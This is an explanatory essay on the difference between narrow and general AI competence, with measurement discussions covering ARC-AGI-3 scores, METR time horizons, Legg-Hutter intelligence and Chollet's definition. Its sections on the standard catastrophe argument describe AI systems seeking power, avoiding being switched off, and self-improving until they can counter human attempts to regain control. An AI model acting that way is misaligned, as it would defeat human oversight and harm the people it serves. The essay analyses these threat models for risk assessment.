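# Narrow and general competence: when does a system that beats humans in some environments pose an AGI threat?

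## What it means to be outcompeted by an intelligence

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), narrow competence means success in a restricted class of settings, and general intelligence means one system's ability to learn to succeed in settings that nobody prepared it for. The difference matters because many things already beat people at something without having taken control of human affairs. Pocket calculators do sums faster than any accountant, chess programs beat world champions, and smallpox, which has no brain, killed people for centuries. The best-known arguments that AI could take control concern systems that would beat people in a far wider range of settings. Anyone judging whether those arguments apply to a particular system therefore has to work out which kinds of superiority they depend on.

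### Environments, goals and opponents

An environment is a setting with its own rules, information and possible actions, in which an observer can judge success at a goal. A chess game between two people in a café is one environment, and their argument over who pays for the coffee is another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes the same parts formally, as dynamics (how the situation changes and what the agent perceives of it) plus a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each action and the change that goes with it).

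The goal defines what counts as success, so changing it can change the winner even when everything else stays the same. A parent playing chess with a six-year-old mostly wants the child to enjoy the afternoon, and a program that forces checkmate in twelve moves serves that goal poorly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) remarks that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth. It is therefore worth asking who chose the goal when someone claims that a system beats humans.

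Whether a system outcompetes humans depends on whether it is compared with a lone person, an expert, a team, or an institution with its tools. A calculator beats someone with a pencil at long division, but not an accountant with a spreadsheet. For tests of AI systems, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the machine under the same instructions and with the same access to tools. This is a sensible way to compare one mind with another, but a weak baseline for questions about danger, because most human power is collective. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) contrasts a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water with an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans, a difference that owes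 very little to their individual brains.

The human baseline also changes over time, because people with better technology are stronger opponents. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could meet any standard by building a superhuman machine and using it. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the date and the tools. A similar problem arises in evaluating the machine. Burnell and colleagues concede that crediting a model with what the software around it adds resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

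To outcompete a baseline opponent is to do reliably better than it at a particular goal in a particular environment. The word "outcompete" means very little unless the opponent, the goal and the environment are all specified.

### Narrow, wide and general

A satellite navigation device finds a route across an unfamiliar city faster than a driver with a paper map, but its competence is narrow, and it cannot help the driver choose a present. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for any new one. He adds that a strong chess program may play moves that no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess.

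Wide competence is success across many different environments, however it comes about. A smartphone has wide competence because it beats its owner at arithmetic, chess, route-finding and remembering telephone numbers. But separate teams wrote the programs for these tasks, and finding routes does not make the phone better at chess. General intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to succeed in new environments without being taught how to handle each one. A person shows it when they move to a foreign country and within a year can use the buses, follow the jokes and hold down an unfamiliar job.

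Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that this range must include possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, and that the agent has to learn and adapt to do well in them. The definition needs this explanation to distinguish the phone from the immigrant.

Some researchers doubt that there is a sharp line between narrow and general systems. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five levels of generality instead. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities. Both points are fair, but there is still a practical difference between a system that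 can pick up an unfamiliar task and one whose makers have to add it. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, and humans are quite general but not completely so.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at or above the human level. An everyday picture would be a remote temp who keeps the accounts one week and handles complaints the next, after a short briefing, and who turns out to be software. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, as Burnell and colleagues recount. Its definitions differ mostly over which humans set the level:

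- Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "human level" has that meaning here unless a named author means something else.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records a definition common in expert surveys, on which a machine must do most human professions as well as a typical person.
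- Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that no human being meets that standard.

A system could meet the least demanding of these definitions and fall far short of the most demanding, so a claim that AGI has arrived is hard to assess until the person making it says which definition they mean.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. For example, it would do in one year the work that everyone in a very large drug company could do on one disease in a decade. It would have to manage this in virtually every field, so they exclude AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts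 the structure of proteins), because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since it would still face physical and computational limits.

### The standard argument for catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about the future of AI, gives a compact version of the usual case in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. In outline it runs:

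1. People will very likely build some advanced AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will tend to be bad for people.
3. The systems will likely have the power to achieve their goals even against human will. (This step assumes success across many environments.)
4. There is therefore some chance that the future will run against long-run human welfare.

The first step requires a system to pursue goals only in a broad sense. AI Impacts' longer treatment, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, says a system pursues a goal if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. Companies have commercial reasons to build such systems, and training might also produce them by accident.

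*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second step with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. A designer who writes down an objective may leave out something just as important. The step also draws on the idea of instrumental goals, which are useful as a means to almost any end. For example, a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with more resources. This idea is near the centre of the six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans, so a badly chosen goal can lead to conflict.

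The third step is the one that depends on breadth. People who oppose a system can avoid the environments where it is strong. They can cut its electricity, close its bank account, take its owners to court or send the police, and each of these is a different environment. To get its way against human will, the system must do well enough in whichever one people choose. AI Impacts assumes this breadth at the start of the longer version of its argument, which concerns systems "at least as capable as any human at approximately all tasks". That assumption makes the third step at least plausible, but the argument as written does not apply to a system that wins at twelve tasks, or even two hundred.

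Other wordings assume less. One AI Impacts scenario of AI takeover requires only that systems be better than a human at many economically valuable tasks, including strategic decision-making. That task is probably the most important, because strategy includes choosing which contest to enter next. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, developers make systems that are "highly competent, and so gain the power to achieve their goals", with only the words "and so" to connect competence to power. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version that explains this step in more detail, in which a system improves its own intelligence, the improved system is better at making further improvements, and the cycle ends in a system that can anticipate and counter any human attempt to regain control.

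Grace argues that there is a large gap between being smarter than a person and being stronger than a society. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. However, she also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with one another. If so, mistaking individual intelligence for the source of human power might make little difference to the outcome. Her objection does show that the third step should compare AI systems with organised humanity and its tools.

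### Two inferences

People can observe a system beating humans at particular tasks, but they have to infer whether it is generally intelligent or dangerous. One inference is that a system that beats humans in many environments is a general intelligence. Another is that a system that beats humans in some environments could end human control or human life. People often make both inferences together, but either can be wrong while the other is right.

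A smartphone outperforms people at many tasks without being generally intelligent, so wide success alone doesn't establish general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to satisfying a definition of AGI without having whatever the definition was meant to capture, and that broad enough training in advance can pass for learning. The history of chess gives this some support. Chess once looked like a test of intellect, but Legg and Hutter observe that computers came to play it well mostly through brute-force search, the rapid checking of enormous numbers of positions. Breadth is surely still some evidence of generality. Aguirre points out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 learned to generate text and gained many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended, whereas a smartphone's chess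 program has to be written separately from its map. How strongly wide success supports a claim of generality therefore depends on how the system achieved it.

A system that beats humans in some environments won't necessarily end human control or human life, as the calculator shows. AI Impacts gives the same example as a sceptic's reply to the second species argument, which holds that humans dominate other animals through superior cognitive abilities and would therefore lose control to any AI with better ones. A calculator is better than every human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. The sceptic's other example is insects, which live almost everywhere without being very intelligent. But this example also suggests that a system might do enormous damage without much intelligence, provided that it wins in an environment people cannot live without, as a fatal infection does in the lungs.

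### Three verdicts

An assessment of a system that beats humans somewhere can come out in three ways.

*Limited harm* is damage that people can stop or recover from. It may still be serious damage, with deaths and ruined businesses.

*Catastrophe without generality* is irreversible harm on a vast scale from a system with only narrow competence. It includes harms short of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, also counts the permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes, though Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the word "existential" for extinction.

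Here, *AGI threat* has a stricter meaning than in ordinary use. It refers to a system that could keep defeating deliberate human opposition wherever people moved the contest. Whether the system would do so depends on its goals, which the first two steps of the standard argument address. Not every AGI is a threat in this sense. One machine with the abilities of a median adult would lose to a determined police force, much as a median adult would, but a million fast copies that shared what they learned might not.

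Swoboda and colleagues give a good reason to keep the last two verdicts separate, even though both can end in disaster for everyone. They find two main pathways to extinction in the literature, one through accident or misuse and one through AI that pursues its own goals, and the two rest on different assumptions about what the AI can do. For misuse, they cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues had a system for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. That system could not have stopped a person from switching it off. The misaligned-AI pathway typically assumes AGI or superintelligence.

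A frightening result in chemistry is therefore poor evidence that a machine could outmanoeuvre a government, and even convincing proof that a system is narrow does not show that it is safe. The two threats also require different defences. One good countermeasure, such as an antidote, may be enough against a toxic molecule because the molecule does not adapt. An opponent that keeps adapting will look for a way around each countermeasure, so defenders will need new ones.

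### The assessor's questions

Five questions, in this order, lead to a verdict.

1. *Where does it win?* The answer names the environment, the goal and the human baseline. If the system wins only against a lone person without tools, much of the alarm may end here.
2. *Is the success general?* Someone has to find out whether the system can learn to succeed where nobody prepared it, or whether its makers covered each environment separately. A "no" makes an AGI threat much less likely and leaves catastrophe without generality entirely open.
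3. *Can people move the contest?* To move the contest is to change the environment so that the system must compete where it is weak. People have to be able to do this in practice and in time, which is a harder condition than its being possible on paper.
4. *Can the system convert its advantage?* Conversion means using success in one environment to gain resources or abilities that bring success in others. A system that earns money can hire people and buy computers, and then the answer to the third question may not hold for long.
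5. *Is a loss reversible?* If it is, people can afford to be wrong about some of the earlier answers and try again.

People may still be able to control a system that outcompetes them in one environment by acting outside that environment. They can put away a calculator that is better than them at arithmetic, or stop playing against a chess engine that no human can beat. Smallpox killed unvaccinated people until vaccination defeated it. Humanity as a whole recovered, but so many people had died by then that it is hard to describe the harm as limited.

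## Measuring where and how widely a system beats humans

Anyone who wants to show that a system beats humans somewhere has to make five choices, preferably before seeing any results.

1. *The environments.* The assessor lists the settings in which the system and the people will compete, and decides how much each one counts. A test made up of programming tasks is mostly evidence about programming.
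2. *The human baseline.* The opponents may be members of the public or experts, and the figure for them may describe a typical person, the best one, or whatever at least someone in the group managed.
3. *The measure of success.* Finishing a task, finishing it in few moves and finishing it cheaply are different achievements.
4. *The required reliability.* A thief who tries every car door in the street needs only one to open, but a pilot has to land safely every time.
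5. *The aids.* Both sides may have notes, calculators, software or colleagues, and a comparison should state who had what.

Any of these choices can reverse the result while the system and the people stay exactly the same.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same private set of games. The model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

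The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, which consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games.

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns roughly (*h*/*a*)² for that level, so a system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more than early ones, and beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. The total score is therefore not the share of games won. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 62.7%, and a model that matched the baseline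 on most levels but never finished the rest might get the same score.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, and these differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long histories instead of dropping them. This difference affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the first.

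In July, OpenAI objected to the older official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it kept its reasoning and had its history condensed. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the explanation is convincing.

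There is also good reason to be suspicious of scores obtained with helper software. A harness that researchers built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built them. That objection is strong against aids that contain hints about particular games, but much weaker against a general memory, which works the same way in any environment and which the model's ordinary users already have. The more relevant score for judging danger is the one the system gets with the aids it will have outside the test.

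Two models' scores are comparable only if both models were tested in the same set-up. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested in a different set-up, the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same comparison.

The human baseline needs just as much care. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people in a panel of about ten finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public in San Francisco finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. Everyone who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried one of the hardest did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games.

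So Astra's weaker result is probably better than an average tester would have done, even though it looks like a failure beside "humans solve 100%". The private games are harder than the public ones, so the 48% probably overstates how well a human would do on them. The official baseline lies between these two standards. It is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

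The result also depends on whether the assessor compares actions or cost. In the Provider Adapter harness with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. That is nearly twenty times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

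In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize notes that its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. The result therefore compares Astra with tools to people without any, and it doesn't show how Astra would do against a team of programmers with laptops.

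ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most paid work lacks.

### How often is often enough

Another widely used measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle, measured by how long a skilled human needs rather than how long the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

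The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

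$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at 80% reliability was 27 minutes. Those two points imply a gentle slope, with a β of about 0.58. If the same curve held at 90% reliability, the horizon would be a little under seven minutes.

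The required reliability can change which of two models is ahead. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, nearly two hours shorter than Opus 4.5's. Its 80% horizon was 32 minutes, five minutes longer than Opus 4.5's. That five-minute difference is well within the margin of error, but Opus 4.5 certainly doesn't keep its lead of nearly two hours at 80% reliability.

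Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failure does and whether the system can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but real attempts are less independent. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with that last group. An attacker who can pick targets therefore gets more out of a system that succeeds half the time than an employer who has to give it whatever work comes in.

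A model's measured horizon also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the one for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Individual estimates are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty-one. Even in the newer collection, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

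The human in this comparison is skilled but new to the job. METR advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelance contractor, because someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Press accounts of it suggest that models are much stronger at technical tasks than at tasks that call for judgement, where they did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish technical jobs that take a person about a working week, and that this length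 is doubling every 3.6 months. On the judgement tasks, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Both articles relay other outlets' reports, so their details are provisional.

Results vary similarly within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when they monitor training runs, and 25% of the time when they write the code that serves models to users. Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. At the very least, an assessor should not assume, without checking, that a horizon measured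 on tidy tasks also holds for untidy ones.

### Adding up the environments

Instead of choosing a few environments, an assessor could in principle include all of them. Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, which supplied the definition of intelligence as success across a wide range of environments, also turns that definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

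- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything the agent has perceived and done so far.
- μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
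- 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards over all the environments in *E*.
- Υ(π), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments dominate the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to write down counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting as a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The formula scores one agent at a time, so comparing a system with humans would require scoring the humans too. Nobody can calculate either score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no procedure can find *K* for every environment.

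An example with five environments shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a specialist system is perfect in the first and poor in the other four, while a human is mediocre in all five.

| Environment | Specialist's score | Human's score | Unequal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
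| 5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The human scores 0.55 under either weighting. With the unequal weights, the specialist scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 and wins. With equal weights, it scores 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 and loses. The specialist wins whenever the first environment has more than 43.75% of the weight, so someone who wants a particular winner can argue for weights that produce it.

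Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't fully settle the weights by mathematics, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. But because *K* is in an exponent, a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

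In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely relative to the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button, they construct a machine on which the most heavily weighted environments give no further reward to an agent once it departs from that rule. On that machine, an agent that follows the rule scores almost as high as any agent can. They also show that the theoretically ideal agent for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

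People could agree to use a natural-looking reference machine, which would rule out the most contrived examples. The scores would still depend on that choice, much as METR's depend on its collection of tasks. One side comes out ahead under every choice of weights only if it does at least as well in all environments and better in some.

An average may be the wrong measure for judging how dangerous a system is. If people can choose where to oppose the specialist, its score of 0.2 matters most, because they will choose one of the four environments where it is weak. If people cannot live without the first environment, the specialist's score of 1.0 there matters most, and its failures elsewhere do little to reduce the danger. An assessor should therefore keep the separate scores.

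### Generality apart from capability

A single total also mixes up how much a system can do with how evenly it does it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls, and is highest when the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

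Suppose two students take an exam with questions at ten levels of difficulty. One correctly answers every question up to level five and none above it. The other correctly answers half of the questions at every level, including some very hard ones, but misses some very easy ones. They have the same capability, since the areas under their curves are equal, but the first is far more general. The second has unexplained gaps, which is roughly what people mean when they call an AI model's abilities jagged.

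METR's curves are of this type, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes humans. By this standard, Opus 4.5 was more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on long tasks but less general across METR's collection, because its 50% horizon was longer and its 80% horizon was shorter.

Under this measure, a very limited system can have very high generality. An animal that manages every easy task and no hard ones is general in this sense but poses no danger, so a generality score means little without a capability score. The result also depends on who defines difficulty. Long multiplication is hard for people and easy for a calculator, while folding a towel is easy for people and hard for most robots. If the assessor uses human difficulty, a machine may look erratic just because different tasks are hard for it, and humans will tend to look more general than they otherwise might.

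### A system that never loses

A much stricter approach is to call a system superhuman only if people can't beat it at anything. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines it in terms of game theory, where a game is any situation in which each side's payoff depends on what both sides do. The two sides play repeatedly and swap roles, so that neither benefits from going first. One outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher however many times they repeat the contest. A superhuman AGI then has to meet three conditions:

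- It outperforms a representative human in at least one game.
- The human does not outperform it in any game.
- Human experts do not judge its strategy in any game to be below average for human players.

Ismail proves that no such system can exist if three assumptions hold. The first, *Access*, is that the human can read and copy the program's source code, and so knows its strategy. The second, *Rationality*, is that the human picks the best possible response to that strategy. The third, *Freedom of the Mind*, is that the program has no access to the human's brain and cannot make a digital copy of it, so it cannot reliably predict what the human will do.

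The proof needs only one game in which the system fails. Ismail uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but the player who stops gets the larger share. On the last turn, the player does better by stopping. The other player can foresee this and should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to stopping on the first turn. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue for a while instead and earn more as a result.

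1. Suppose that the program follows the logic and stops at once. It then earns much less than ordinary people do, so experts would call its strategy below average. Ismail calculates that the same is true of a program that stops at once more than three-quarters of the time.
2. The program must therefore continue on its first turn at least a quarter of the time.
3. The human has read the code and knows how likely the program is to stop at each point, so they can choose the most profitable moment to stop first. The program cannot do the same to the human.
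4. The human ends up with the higher payoff in both roles and outperforms the program. This breaks the second condition, so the program was not superhuman after all.

Ismail explains that the argument fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped. A human who cannot see the code has to guess the program's strategy and may guess wrong. A human who is not rational may lose even if they can see the code. If the program can simulate the human's brain, it may be able to outguess them. He concludes that governments should strictly regulate the digital cloning of brains and that AI research should be widely accessible.

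The assumptions are quite generous to the human. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and people can't tell what it will do next by reading them. A person could run a copy and watch, but finding the best response in a complicated contest is much harder. In chess, the person would have to work out how to beat the strongest engine in the world, and access to its code would not by itself make them able to do that.

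Even if the theorem applied perfectly, it would be no reason to feel safe, because something can fail the definition of superhuman and still be dangerous, as smallpox was. A single loss disqualifies a system, so a program that could defeat any army and empty any bank account would not count as superhuman if it did slightly worse than a human in the centipede game. People cannot force a hostile system to play that game, and "losing" it can simply mean taking the smaller share of a larger total.

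### Efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to a given person in a given domain if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance".

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person in a domain if the person cannot predict the direction of any errors in its estimates. If a driver knows that a navigation device always underestimates the time it takes to cross the city centre, the device is not efficient relative to that driver in that domain. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy the person can think of. Prices in heavily traded stock markets are the usual comparison for epistemic efficiency, and chess programs for instrumental efficiency.

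When an ordinary person sees a strong chess program make a strange move, they should assume the move is good. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might correctly identify a mistake. The same program can therefore be efficient relative to one person and not to another, and it can beat the grandmaster in almost every game without being efficient relative to them. An assessor can test for efficiency by asking people to write down, before the system acts, where it will go wrong, and by not counting mistakes they notice only afterwards.

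A commenter on the Arbital page objects that arguments about dangerous AI rarely need a property as strong as efficiency, because systems that are smarter than people in only some ways already create the safety problem. The reply is that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive ability, and that the concept helps correct claims that a very capable AI would follow a plan anyone could improve in five minutes. The objection seems right about what makes a system dangerous. A system with predictable errors can still do damage before people are in a position to exploit those errors.

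## Telling wide success apart from general intelligence

Two systems can score the same in fifty environments and behave completely differently in the fifty-first. One may have taught itself to handle each environment, while the other may consist of fifty programs that fifty teams wrote. An assessor therefore needs to know how a system achieved its scores.

### Three routes to wide success

A system can come to succeed widely in at least three ways:

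- *A learner* is one system that picks up new tasks by itself, as a new employee does.
- *A stock of skills* is one system with many separate abilities that its makers put there, like the apps on a smartphone.
- *A network of specialists* is a group of narrow systems with something to coordinate them. A building contractor who can't plaster a wall or wire a house, but knows people who can, runs a network of this kind.

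Suppose all three systems are equally good at getting goods through customs at a port. Overnight, the port replaces its procedure with new forms, new categories, and a website that rejects faulty applications without properly explaining why. Each system must get a container of furniture released, and nobody has prepared them for the new rules.

The learner reads the guidance, guesses a category for the furniture and gets a rejection. It compares the rejection with what it entered, changes one answer and tries again. The fourth application succeeds. The next container takes only one attempt because the learner remembers what it learned.

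The system has no skill for the new procedure, so it falls back on the nearest one it has, filling in the old forms, and the application fails. The system may still get through if another of its skills happens to fit. Otherwise it will make the same mistakes with the tenth container as with the first, until its makers update it.

The network's coordinator divides up the job. It gives the guidance to a specialist in regulations and the invoices to a specialist in extracting figures, then passes both results to a specialist in forms. If that covers the whole job, the port releases the container, although no member of the network could have done it all alone. But if none of them can work out why the website rejects oak tables, the coordinator has to find an outside specialist, divide the job differently or have a new specialist built.

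A single success at an unfamiliar task is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a system with many skills will sometimes have one that fits. We learn more by comparing how the system handles the first container and the tenth, and asking who was responsible for the improvement. If engineers rewrote the system in between, at least some of the intelligence behind the improvement was theirs.

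### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the product of intelligence and that researchers keep mistaking it for intelligence itself. An engineer who writes a chess program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. The mistake is natural because skill and intelligence go together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine may have become good at chess in a way that doesn't require this general ability to learn.

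According to Chollet, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His example is a program that stores an enormous table of situations in a video game, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With enough entries, such a program could master any video game, but it would still be useless at everything else.

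His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, across a stated range of tasks. The definition also accounts for how much those tasks differ from anything the system has met before. Suppose two people pass the same Portuguese exam with the same mark. One already spoke Spanish and took 600 hours of lessons, while the other spoke only Korean and took 300. They have the same skill, but the Korean speaker acquired it far more efficiently. And if the exam only repeated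 exercises from the textbook, their marks are little evidence of how well either would manage in Lisbon.

He also distinguishes four degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its makers fully worked out | A program that has checked every position in noughts and crosses |
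| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across many related tasks | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that resemble old ones only abstractly | Humans, and possibly some other animals |

In 2019 Chollet placed the leading AI models at the local level. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this is now too low for the best models, but success at small puzzle games still falls far short of what the last row of the table describes.

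*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills captures everything people mean by the word, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

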